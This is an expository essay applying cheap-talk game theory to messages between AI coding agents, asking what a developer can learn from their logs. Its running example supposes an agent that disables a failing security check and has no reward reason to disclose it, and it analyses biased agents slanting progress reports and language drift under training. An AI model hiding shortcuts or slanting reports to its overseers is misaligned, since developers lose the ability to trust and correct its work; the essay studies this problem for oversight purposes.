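# Cheap-talk theory and the self-reports of AI agents trained to cooperate

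## Background: two agents, one reward and a developer who reads the messages

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that senders lose nothing by sending, that commit nobody to anything and that nobody can verify. Much ordinary conversation at work fits this description, such as a colleague saying that a report is nearly done. Economists study when a listener can learn from such messages anyway. The same question now applies to teams of AI agents, which are programs based on language models that carry out long tasks such as writing software. The agents in a team write to each other as they work, and a developer who reads their messages hopes to learn what they know, what they plan and what they got wrong.

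Cheap-talk theory is much older than its application to AI agents. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course notes *Lecture 4*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with noting in 1960 that talk affects parties who want the same outcome differently from parties who want opposite ones. The philosopher David Lewis asked in *Convention* (1969) how signals come to have meaning, and answered that a sender and a receiver with a common interest can settle on any signals so long as both keep to them. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the cases between Schelling's two extremes and showed that a sender whose interests partly conflict with the receiver's can still convey some information, though only coarsely.

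A message can be believable even if it is free to send. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, trace doubts about this to a verbal confusion: the words do not directly affect anyone's payoff, but the listener's response to them does. In their example, a firm, Rayco, must place a new employee, Sally, in one of two jobs. Sally knows her ability and Rayco does not. Both want her in the demanding job if her ability is high and in the easier one if it is low. Sally tells the truth, because a lie would put her in a job she would dislike. If she instead wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, Rayco would learn nothing from her claim to high ability, since she would make it in either case.

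### The running example

Two agents share the job of replacing a web service's login system. Agent A works first and stops partway. Only A then knows how much work remains, a number θ between 0 (finished) and 1 (everything still to do), with every value equally likely beforehand. Only A also knows whether it took a shortcut that weakens the code, such as switching off a security check that kept failing. A, the sender, sends a message to its partner, agent B, which cannot see A's workspace and must decide how much effort to commit. The developer takes no part in the exchange but reads the message log afterwards.

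The agents have a shared payoff, meaning one reward that both of them receive. If *a* stands for B's effort, on the same scale as θ, the reward is

−(a − θ)²

which is highest, at zero, when the effort equals the work remaining. If θ is 0.7 and B commits 0.5, each agent gets −0.04. Too little effort leaves the job undone and too much wastes computing time; the formula treats the two errors alike, which is a simplification. It also leaves out the flag. The reward comes from automatic tests, and in the basic version of the example those tests miss the shortcut. The developer, who has to run the code, cares about it a good deal.

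A self-report is a message about the sender's own state (its progress, confidence, plan or mistakes). "About a third is left" and "I disabled the session check" are self-reports, whereas "the library's documentation is out of date" is a report about the world. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which matches concepts in game theory to concepts in machine learning, classifies self-reports under mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which participants do best by reporting truthfully. In mechanism design the report is meant for the designer, but in the coding example it is meant for B, and the developer also reads it.

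Real systems share parts of this example. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gives five copies of one model private workspaces and, in some conditions, a message board that each copy sees only if it chooses to read it. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares two channels. In one, the agents append messages to a single file, so a developer can read the whole conversation later. In the other, each agent's inbox empties when the agent reads it, so a developer would have to arrange for the messages to be copied elsewhere.

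The conditions for cheap talk hold fairly well in such settings. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 coding tasks in which the two assigned features could conflict. The agents worked in separate containers and had a messaging tool. Agents running on models from 2025 made unverifiable claims about the state of their code and broke explicit promises to each other, so the messages were neither checked nor binding. The theory also assumes that communication uses no resources, which is only approximately true here because writing and reading messages takes time and computation.

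### Equilibrium and babbling

A's strategy assigns a message to every combination of private facts, and B's strategy assigns an effort to every message. The two strategies form an equilibrium if neither agent could gain by changing only its own. Economists usually also require B's beliefs to follow from A's strategy by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

Suppose A states θ exactly and B commits that much effort. Both earn zero, the maximum, so neither can gain by changing strategy, and this is an equilibrium. Now suppose that A's messages are unrelated to θ and B ignores them. B's best choice is then the average value of θ, 1/2, and the expected reward is −1/12. This is also an equilibrium. A cannot gain by sending informative messages, because B would ignore them, and B has no reason to pay attention to messages unrelated to θ. Game theorists call this a babbling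 equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin point out that every cheap-talk game has one.

There are other equilibria in between. For example, A could reveal only whether θ is below or above one half. B would then choose an effort of 1/4 or 3/4, and the expected reward would rise to −1/48. Neither agent would gain by changing its strategy alone, though both would be better off if they switched together to exact reports.

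Equilibrium also doesn't determine which message stands for which state. Garrido-Merchán works through the smallest case, with two equally likely states and a reward of 1 to both agents if the receiver's action matches the state. Without messages, they earn 0.5 on average. With a different symbol for each state, they earn 1, and they earn the same if both agents swap the symbols. Separate training runs will therefore generally end in incompatible codes, where a code is the mapping from states to messages that the agents settle on. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally could likewise say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided that Rayco understood her.

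They also argue that babbling is an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Agents built on language models also start from the usual meanings, but whether they keep those meanings depends on how developers train them.

### How training on a shared reward shapes the messages

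Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version for language models in which an agent's prompt is its observation, its complete response is its action, and all agents receive one joint reward. In the coding job, the agents would make several attempts. In each attempt, A writes a message, B reads it and commits some effort, and the tests produce a single score for the team. The training algorithm compares each score with the average and adjusts both agents so that whatever they wrote in the better attempts becomes more likely. MAGRPO, a training method that *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) builds on, has this form, with the same score entering every agent's update. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration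 Traces* (2026) reports that MAGRPO's developers used it on writing and coding tasks. The update covers A's message along with everything else A wrote, but the reward has no term for the message's accuracy or readability. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, no gradient (the direction in which training moves an agent's parameters) reaches the speaker except through the listener's behaviour. If B commits 0.4 after reading "nearly there" and the team scores well, the agents come to use "nearly there" to mean an effort of 0.4.

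Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that rewarding only the final answer lets a model's intermediate text drift without limit from human language, while training on written examples keeps the drift within a finite bound. Their theorem concerns a single model's reasoning text and shows only what drift is possible, so it does not establish that messages between agents will become unreadable. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela that is closer to the case of A and B. They took agents already trained to communicate in human language, trained them further on a reward unrelated to language, and saw substantial drift.

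Developers can reward the content of messages instead. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach because final outcomes give limited feedback on the value of any one message. Its agents each see part of a table of ratings and must jointly pick the best option. A statement earns an information reward only if it is correct, is based on something the speaker has seen, and raises the probability that teammates should assign to the right answer. A program can check these statements because every claim corresponds to a cell in the table. Developers have no such table for the work remaining in a half-finished login system, let alone for shortcuts that the tests miss.

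### Two measures of informativeness

Messages reveal more or less, and it helps to have a number for how much. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, a simulation study of learning programs that play Crawford and Sobel's game, use

I(θ; m) / H(θ)

where *m* is the message. The denominator is the entropy of the state, the uncertainty about θ before any message arrives; for *n* equally likely values it is log₂ *n* bits. The numerator is the mutual information, the number of bits by which the message reduces that uncertainty on average. The ratio is 1 if the message pins down the state and 0 if the two are independent. It needs a finite list of possible states, so Condorelli and Furlan replace the continuous range by six points: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

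Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, measure the share of the state's variance that the message removes:

1 − E[Var(θ | m)] / Var(θ)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and Var(θ | m) is the variance that remains for a reader who knows the message. This measure also runs from 0 to 1. Because the reward in the coding example is a squared error, the measure equals the fraction of the possible gain from communication that the team gets. When A reveals only which half θ lies in, the variance falls from 1/12 to 1/48, so the message removes three quarters of it.

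The two measures can disagree sharply. The values below follow directly from the definitions, for the six-point range.

| What A's message reveals | Mutual information ÷ entropy | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (babbling) | 0 | 0 |
| Whether θ is in the lower or upper half | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Whether θ is at an end of the range (0 or 1) or in between | 0.36 | 0 |
| θ exactly | 1 | 1 |

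The third row adapts an example from Calvano and colleagues. Whether a message places θ at one of the two ends or in between, the average of θ stays at 1/2, so B commits the same effort and the team gains nothing. But a developer might be very interested to learn that the job is either finished or untouched. The variance measure is therefore the natural one for B, while mutual information also counts distinctions that B can't use but an outsider may want.

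Each measure applies to one named fact at a time. A message can score 1 for the work remaining and 0 for the shortcut, so a developer who sees only the first score could badly misjudge how open the agents are. Both scores apply only to a reader who knows A's code, and someone who doesn't may learn much less from the message.

Neither score depends on whether B attends to the messages. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents on simple games in which sending a message had no direct effect on reward. They found cases where an agent's messages carried information about its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. A developer could still learn from such messages, even though they don't help the team.

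### The two questions

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a receiver acts on a sender's message, and the action affects both of them. The developer in the coding example is neither sender nor receiver, so the theorems do not apply directly to the developer, and drawing conclusions from them about the log requires a further inference.

Messages between agents with identical payoffs may not inform an outsider. A and B want the same effort in every state, so their incentives don't prevent them from understanding each other perfectly. But A's messages only need to cover what B can use, in whatever code B has learned to read, and they may leave out the flag.

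When the agents' objectives only partly agree with the developer's, the disagreement gives A no motive to slant its messages as long as the developer only reads them, because nothing the developer does affects A's reward. Once the developer starts to act on the log, for example by extending a deadline or ordering the work redone, and the agents' reward depends on that decision, A has a second audience whose reactions it can influence.

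## How a conflict of interest limits what a message reveals

A sender has a motive to slant its messages whenever it wants the reader to act differently from how a fully informed reader would. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information still gets through. Economists mostly use the version of their model in which every state is equally likely and losses are quadratic. The coding example needs only one change to fit this version.

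Suppose that A's reward, on top of the score it shares with B, now includes a small bonus that grows with B's effort, because the developer wants to encourage early delivery. B still wants an effort equal to the work remaining, θ. A wants θ + b. Leaving out terms that B's effort doesn't affect, the payoffs are

B: −(a − θ)²

A: −(a − θ − b)²

The number b is the bias, the distance between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver wants in the same state. A bonus of 0.08 per unit of effort gives b = 0.04, so A wants B's effort to exceed the remaining work by 4% of a full job. Both agents know b, so B knows the direction and size of A's bias. The same formulas apply if the receiver is a developer who reads A's message and then grants computing time.

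Exact reporting is not an equilibrium when b is above zero. Suppose B takes A's figures at face value. With half the work remaining and b = 0.04, A would report 0.54 and get the effort it wants. If B learned to subtract 0.04 from every figure, A would gain by adding 0.08, and so on. In general, if A's messages revealed θ exactly, B would commit θ and A would lose b². A could avoid that loss by sending the message it would send in state θ + b.

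This argument works only if the sender can misreport the state by a small amount. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. A sender in state 0 does better by posing as 1/4, since it then misses its target by 1/16 instead of 3/16. If the bias were below 1/8, half the gap between neighbouring states, even the smallest lie would leave the sender further from its target than the truth would, and exact reports would again be an equilibrium. On the six-point range that Condorelli and Furlan use in their simulations, the cutoff is b = 0.1 by the same reasoning. This exception applies only when the state itself is discrete, so restricting A to a few set phrases doesn't create it if the work remaining varies continuously.

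### Messages that name only an interval

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval the state lies in. Economists call this a partition equilibrium.

To see why, suppose B commits different efforts after two different messages. A wants the effort to be close to θ + b, so A likes both efforts equally in one state, *t*, and prefers the lower effort below *t* and the higher one above it. A therefore sends the message that leads to the lower effort only when θ is at most *t*, and B responds to it with an effort of at most *t*. In state *t*, A's target of t + b must lie midway between the two efforts, so the higher effort is at least t + 2b. Any two efforts that B commits in equilibrium are thus at least 2b apart, and only a finite number of them fit between 0 and 1. Wolitzky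 sets out the argument for more general payoffs. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

The same condition fixes where the boundaries lie. Let one interval run from *s* to *t* and the next from *t* to *u*. B's best effort is the midpoint of whichever interval A names. In state *t*, A's target must be as far above the lower midpoint as it is below the upper one:

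t + b − (s + t)/2 = (t + u)/2 − t − b

This rearranges to

u − t = (t − s) + 4b

so each interval is 4b longer than the one before. A leans upward, and what stops it from exaggerating at the boundary is that the upper interval is wide enough for its midpoint to overshoot A's target. Reports that little work remains are therefore precise, and reports that a lot remains are vague. The pattern reverses if A wants too little effort from B, as it might if its reward depended on looking nearly finished. Then an admission that most of the job remains is precise, while "nearly done" covers a wide range of states.

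The number of intervals follows from adding up their lengths. If the first has length ℓ, the others have lengths ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and all N of them must fill the range from 0 to 1:

Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The first interval must have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 0.04, that expression is 0.96 for four intervals and 1.6 for five, so A can use at most four. Their lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, with boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and B commits an effort of 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 or 0.755. At the boundary 0.18, A wants an effort of 0.22, which is 0.125 from both 0.095 and 0.345.

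Equilibria with three intervals, two or just one (babbling) also exist at this bias. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to focus on the equilibrium with the most intervals, and Wolitzky summarises a later argument for doing so by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel. Because A's bias is upward, B has no reason to doubt A when it admits that nothing is left to do. Under babbling B commits 0.5, and a finished A loses 0.2116 when b = 0.04. Convincing B that θ is 0 would cut the loss to 0.0016, so A would want to admit it. In the four-interval equilibrium a finished A loses only about 0.0012 and would not gain by admitting it. With a uniform state and squared losses, the equilibrium with the most intervals is the only one in which a finished A has no such incentive.

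### How much information is left

An interval of length L leaves B with a variance of L²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability L. The average remaining variance is therefore the sum of L³/12 over all intervals. Since the lengths average 1/N and rise in steps of 4b, the sum comes to

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the expected squared error that would remain if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the error added by making them unequal. At b = 0.01, A can use seven intervals, and the two terms are 0.0017 and 0.0016. They add up to 0.0033, compared with 1/12, or 0.083, when B knows nothing.

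*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the mutual information these equilibria carry when the state is sorted into 20 equal bins. The table shows these figures beside the share of variance removed, which follows from the formula above.

| Bias b | Most intervals | Boundaries | Share of variance removed | Mutual information ÷ entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
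| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The last two columns differ a great deal. At b = 0.01, B gets 96% of what it could gain from knowing θ, but the message carries only about half the bits needed to place θ in one of the 20 bins. Squared loss hardly penalises small errors, so B does well without fine detail. The same message would be much less useful to a developer who wanted to know exactly how far the job had got.

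An informative equilibrium with two intervals requires 4b < 1. At b = 0.24, just below that limit, A can separate only the lowest 2% of the range from the rest, and its message removes about 6% of the variance. At b = 0.25 and above, the only equilibrium is babbling. A and B still agree that more remaining work calls for more effort, but A's incentive to exaggerate is too strong for B to believe any report.

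The conflict hurts the sender as well. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, use the fact that in equilibrium B's average loss is the variance of θ that remains after the message, and A's is that variance plus b². So before A learns θ, both agents prefer the most informative equilibrium. At b = 0.04, A loses 0.0148 on average. If A could bind itself in advance to report θ exactly, B would believe it and A would lose only b², or 0.0016. But A can't commit itself, because once it knows θ it would always rather distort the report. B would also gain by letting A set the effort, since it would then lose 0.0016 instead of 0.0132.

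These limits apply to a single message that travels directly from A to B, and a less reliable channel can relax them. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) recounts Roger Myerson's example of a sender who uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. A receiver who sees no pigeon can't tell whether the sender stayed silent or the bird got lost, and this doubt makes communication possible where reliable messages would have failed. The paper shows that in the model with squared losses, a small chance of garbling can help both sides at almost every level of bias. In its construction, B answers a low report with somewhat more effort because some low reports are garbled high ones, so A gains less by exaggerating.

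Goltsman and colleagues study a neutral mediator that receives A's report and passes a deliberately noisy recommendation to B. The mediator can improve on babbling for biases up to b = 1/2, twice the limit for a single direct message. Above 1/2, none of the procedures they consider makes communication useful, including an arbitrator whose decision binds B. For biases below 1/8, two rounds of direct conversation do as well as the best mediator. The software that relays messages between AI agents could in principle act as the mediator, but it would have to add the right amount of noise and hide A's original report from B.

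### Nearly aligned interests

For small b, the largest possible N satisfies N² ≈ 1/(2b). Each of the two terms in the formula for the remaining variance is then about b/6, and the total is about b/3. This is roughly a fraction 4b of the original variance of 1/12, so the message removes a fraction of roughly 1 − 4b.

This approximation is good even for quite large biases. When b is at most 0.25, the remaining variance in the most informative equilibrium never exceeds b/3, and it equals b/3 at each bias where the number of intervals falls. Precision does not jump at those points. For example, A loses its lowest interval when b reaches 1/24, leaving three, but that interval has shrunk to nothing by then. A developer who brings an agent's objective slightly closer to the receiver's can therefore expect slightly better reports, at least in this model.

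The intervals narrow more slowly than the bias shrinks. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, shows that with a uniform state the squared length of the interval containing θ is approximately 8bθ. If 90% of the job remains (θ = 0.9) and the bias b is 0.01, A's message names an interval about 0.27 wide, which is about 27 times the bias. Halving that width would require cutting the bias to a quarter.

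The gradual decline also occurs outside this special case. Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, showed that the most informative equilibrium approaches full information transmission as the two sides' preferences converge. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game*, established the same for Crawford and Sobel's general model. Dilmé gives the rate at which this happens when states aren't equally likely and the bias varies from state to state. How likely each state is matters because it affects B's response. If large jobs are more common than small ones, B commits more effort than the midpoint of the interval A names, which partly satisfies A's wish for extra effort and makes finer reports possible.

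Scaling the bias down by the same factor in every state always helps, but reducing it only in some states can make communication worse. Dilmé gives the example of a central bank that pulls its announcements towards a long-term goal. An equivalent coding agent would overstate small jobs and understate large ones, say with a bias of β(1 − 2θ), where β is small. Its intervals lengthen as θ rises through the lower half of the range, where the bias is upward, and shorten through the upper half, where the bias is downward. Dilmé's formula gives a remaining variance of about β/9. Suppose the developer retrains the agent so that it almost stops understating large jobs but still overstates small ones. This removes nearly half of the conflict but makes the reports less precise, because the intervals in the upper half no longer shorten. The remaining variance rises to about 5β/36, a quarter more than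 before.

A more basic exception arises when agents want exactly the same action in every state but disagree about which errors are worse. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) studies this case. Suppose B loses one unit for each unit of error in either direction, whereas A minds excess effort only half as much as a shortfall. If A names an interval, B commits the midpoint, but A would prefer something higher to be safe. This creates a conflict even though b is zero, and the conflict grows with the interval's length. Each interval in a partition equilibrium is then twice as long as the one below it, and the top interval covers at least half the range however many intervals there are.

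Exact reports are also an equilibrium in this example, so the agents could avoid the problem if nothing disturbed their communication. But *Communication between unbiased agents* (Dilmé, 2023) shows that when the two sides weigh small upward and downward mistakes differently, either an arbitrarily small bias or an arbitrarily small error in the sender's observation may make every equilibrium very coarse. *Failure of communication despite close preferences* (Spector, 2002) earlier found another class of games in which communication may fail even when preferences are very close.

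How much this matters depends on what B needs. In the example where each interval is twice as long as the last, the message still removes six sevenths of the variance if there are infinitely many intervals, because most of the lower ones are short. But a developer may be unable to tell a job that is just over half unfinished from one that nobody has started. The exception also depends on a kink in the payoffs, meaning that the penalty for an error changes slope abruptly where the error is zero. Rewards for AI agents can easily have such a kink, for example if the score falls steeply with unfinished work but only gently with unused computing time.

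### Senders who want the same reaction in every state

With a fixed bias, A wants more effort from B when more work remains. Other senders want the same thing whatever the facts. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the examples of salespeople who earn higher commissions on some products and lawyers who want a favourable ruling. If A's reward equalled B's effort, A would be like Sally when she wants the demanding job whatever her ability. A would always send whichever message led to the most effort, and B would learn nothing from it. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses this game and finds only babbling when the two sides meet once, though repeated meetings can sustain much better outcomes for the receiver.

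A could still reveal information that leaves B's effort unchanged, such as whether θ lies in the middle half of the range or outside it. A has no incentive either to lie about this or to tell the truth, so a developer might learn something from such a message but can't rely on it appearing in the log.

Useful messages are possible in one dimension if the sender likes two different reactions equally well. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a broker who earns a fee on every trade, so the broker wants the client to buy or sell as much as possible. When the client's current holdings match the average ideal position, the broker can credibly say whether the ideal position is above or below a cutoff, because the broker earns the same fee whether the client buys or sells.

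A sender with a favourite option can gain credibility by making its recommendation of that option less informative. In Lipnowski and Ravid's main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other bad, with equal odds either way. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 for the first and 0 for neither. The lawmaker passes a reform only if at least 75% sure that it is good. Honest recommendations can't be an equilibrium, since the think tank would always recommend the second reform. But suppose it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is bad. After hearing this recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure, is indifferent between passing the reform and doing nothing, and can pass it half the time. The think tank then expects a payoff of 1 from either recommendation and has no reason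 to deviate. The recommendation for the first reform remains reliable, because the think tank makes it only when that reform is good.

A sender can also be believed when there is more than one quantity to report. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that a sender who wants the same thing whatever the truth is can still make credible comparisons. Suppose the login system has two modules, the work remaining on each is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and A wants as much total effort as possible on both. If A says which module has more left, B commits 2/3 to that one and 1/3 to the other. The total is 1 whichever module A names, so A gains nothing by lying, and B's variance about each module falls by a third. A could also credibly state the exact difference between the two amounts, which would remove half of the variance for each, but not their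 total.

A sender can make a credible comparison even when it gains more from one item than the other. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a news network that wants its audience to take two political scandals seriously but gains four times as much from the first as from the second. The network can't credibly say which scandal is worse, because it would always name the first. But if the possible combinations of seriousness are drawn as a square, the network can credibly reveal which side of a suitably tilted line through the square the truth lies on. The line is tilted so that playing up the first scandal raises the audience's estimate of it only slightly, while playing up the second raises the estimate of the second a lot. The network then has no reason to prefer either message. A line of this kind exists for any continuous payoff that doesn't depend on the state and for any number of dimensions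 above one. If the payoff is also linear, the sender can reveal almost everything about all dimensions but one.

Economists have questioned how far to trust these results, because a sender with such preferences never strictly prefers to be informative. As *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) points out, the sender cares only about how often it sends each message, not whether the message fits the state. In the login example, A could name a module at random and do just as well. Wolitzky notes that if messages had any small side effect on the sender's payoff, that effect, rather than the state, would seem to determine what the sender says.

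The objection is weaker when the sender cares even slightly about the state, since an informative strategy can then be strictly best. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that, with two possible states, adding such a concern eliminates some informative equilibria, but the sender's best equilibrium payoff always remains attainable. Equilibria can also break down when the receiver has a little private information, and *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) finds that some are much more vulnerable to this than others. An easy way to make A care about the state is to also give it a small share of the team's score. A then strictly prefers that B put its effort where more work remains, so it has a reason to name the right module.

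## What agents with identical payoffs need to tell each other

If the developer drops the bonus for early delivery, the bias b is zero and A and B again share the reward −(a − θ)². Neither has a reason to mislead the other, and communicating as well as they can is an equilibrium.

Let V(s, r) be the expected reward when A follows the messaging strategy s and B follows the response strategy r. Both agents receive the same reward, so V is the payoff of each. Let (s*, r*) be a pair of strategies that maximizes V. If A alone switches to another strategy s, its payoff becomes V(s, r*), which can't exceed the maximum, V(s*, r*). The same holds if B alone switches, so (s*, r*) is an equilibrium.

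McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, uses the same kind of property to study elections in which voters want the same outcome but have different information. The argument works for any number of agents. It also works for a channel that carries few messages or garbles some of them, since "best" then means best among the strategies the channel permits. But it depends on identical payoffs. If A and B agreed on the right effort but disagreed about which errors are worse, the best pair of strategies for one might not be the best for the other. V leaves out the developer, so the best pair is the one that scores highest on the tests.

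### Arguments against the poor equilibria

Identical payoffs allow informative messages but don't guarantee them, because babbling and other poor equilibria exist alongside the best one. Each interval in a partition equilibrium is 4b longer than the one before, so at b = 0 all the intervals are equal, and there can be any number of them.

Most methods for discarding implausible equilibria restrict what a receiver may infer from a message that nobody was expected to send. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) explains why these methods don't work when messages don't directly affect payoffs. Agent A can babble by using every available phrase equally often in every state, so no phrase is unexpected.

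Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, proposed a test of equilibria for players who already share a language. The test uses neologisms, which are messages that the sender never uses in the equilibrium but that the receiver would understand. A neologism claiming that the state lies in some set is credible if the states in which the sender would gain from being believed are exactly those in the set. An equilibrium fails the test if the sender could send a credible neologism.

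Under babbling, B always commits 1/2. If A says that less than a third of the work remains and B believes it, B commits 1/6. A prefers 1/6 to 1/2 exactly when θ is closer to 1/6, which means θ is below 1/3. A would therefore want to make the claim exactly when it is true, so B can believe it and babbling fails. In the equilibrium with two intervals, where B commits 1/4 or 3/4, A can credibly say that θ lies between 3/8 and 5/8. A similar claim is available wherever there is a gap between neighbouring efforts, so only exact reports pass at b = 0.

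This reasoning assumes what Farrell and Rabin call a rich language, in which a listener may not believe a message but will understand it. They warn against concluding that people always share as much as their incentives allow. In one of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco will pay her more as a manager who chooses the task than as an employee hired for a particular one, so she would rather not reveal the answer. In one equilibrium she reveals it anyway, but only because Rayco interprets every remark, even "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. When the agents share a payoff, A has nothing to gain by withholding what it knows.

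The test is much less helpful once interests diverge. Chen and colleagues point out that in the version of Crawford and Sobel's model with uniform states and squared losses, no equilibrium passes when more than one exists. At b = 0.04, the test would reject all four equilibria, including the most informative. The test does have some experimental support. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that people play a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it passes the test, and that the credibility of new messages helps predict how senders depart from an equilibrium.

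Chen and colleagues propose that a finished A must do at least as well in equilibrium as it would if it could prove that it has finished. This condition selects the most informative equilibrium at b = 0.04. They assume a positive bias, but the condition is also easy to apply at b = 0. With N equal intervals, a finished A gets an effort of 1/(2N) and loses 1/(4N²), whereas it would lose nothing if it could prove that no work remained. The condition therefore rules out every coarse equilibrium but allows exact reports.

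To justify the condition, they either add a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver always believes it, or slightly lower the sender's payoff for lying. As these changes shrink to zero, the equilibria that remain satisfy the condition, provided that the sender sends higher messages in higher states and the receiver responds to higher messages with higher actions. An agent built on a language model that sometimes just reports what it finds would fit the sender in the first version fairly well.

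The condition is less decisive when θ has only a few possible values. In an example from Chen and colleagues, θ is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. A can reveal 0 and use one message for the other two states, after which B commits 3/4. This equilibrium satisfies the condition because a finished agent (θ = 0) gets exactly what it wants, even though exact reports would be better for both A and B. At b = 0, the equilibrium fails Farrell's test, because A could credibly say that θ is 1/2.

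A different approach starts from a shared ordering of the messages. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with two equally likely states, high and low, and the messages "high" and "low". Both players get 2 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 if it doesn't, so ignoring the messages yields 1 on average. Suppose both players know that nobody uses the words in reverse. Honest reporting then yields 2 if the receiver listens and 1 if it doesn't, while every other remaining strategy yields 1 regardless, so the sender can't lose by being honest and may gain. Without the shared ordering, honesty might backfire, because a receiver who read the words backwards would get every case wrong. The argument also needs the comparison of the sender's strategies, because babbling is still an equilibrium with the ordering alone.

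These arguments all concern players who reason about what words ordinarily mean. Agents trained on a shared score adjust to rewards instead, and whether they reach the same outcome is a separate question.

### What the messages can leave out

Even in the best equilibrium, A only has to tell B enough to choose the right action. If the reward depends only on θ and B's effort, exact reports of θ already earn the maximum reward, zero, so the team does equally well whether A always discloses shortcuts or never does. None of the arguments for better equilibria is a reason to disclose them. If writing or reading a sentence about the shortcut lowers the reward at all, leaving it out is strictly better.

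A doesn't need to describe its state. Wolitzky shows that players can reproduce any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game with messages that name the receiver's response. A log in which A writes only instructions such as "commit 0.4" would serve the team as well as a full account of the work. In this example the developer could infer θ from 0.4, but in general, states that call for the same action can share an instruction, and the log then doesn't distinguish them.

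Calvano and colleagues describe a code with one message for states 0 and 1 and another for the rest. At b = 0, this code is also an equilibrium. It is informative, but B commits 1/2 after either message, so A would lose nothing by choosing its message at random.

The same reasoning applies to statements of confidence. Suppose A has only an estimate of the remaining work, with mean μ and variance v. The expected reward from an effort *a* is

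−(a − μ)² − v

so B should commit μ however unsure A is. The team gains nothing if A adds that it is guessing. A's confidence becomes useful if B can form an estimate of its own, since B should then give more weight to the more reliable of the two.

A has to tell B about a shortcut if it changes what B should do. Suppose A takes a shortcut in one job out of ten, independently of θ, and B must choose between building directly on A's code and repairing it first. Building on a shortcut makes later tests fail and lowers the team's payoff by 0.1. A repair lowers it by 0.02, whether or not the code needed it. If A doesn't mention shortcuts, B does better to build directly, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If A discloses them, B repairs only the faulty code, and the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The team can't do this well unless B knows when A has taken a shortcut, so A reveals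 shortcuts in every best equilibrium, in whatever words B understands.

If a repair lowered the shared payoff by 0.15, B would build on the faulty code even if it knew about the shortcut, so disclosure would again add nothing to the payoff. The agents therefore have a reason to report a fault only if they would repair it, though a developer may care more about the faults they would leave in place.

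Sometimes A can tell B everything it needs to know without mentioning the shortcut. Suppose repairing the shortcut only adds 0.2 to the effort required, and B will find it anyway while working. B then needs to know only the total effort required. A total of 0.5 could mean a clean job with half the work remaining, or a job with a shortcut and 0.3 of the work remaining. B commits the right effort in both cases, but a developer reading the message can't tell whether there was a shortcut.

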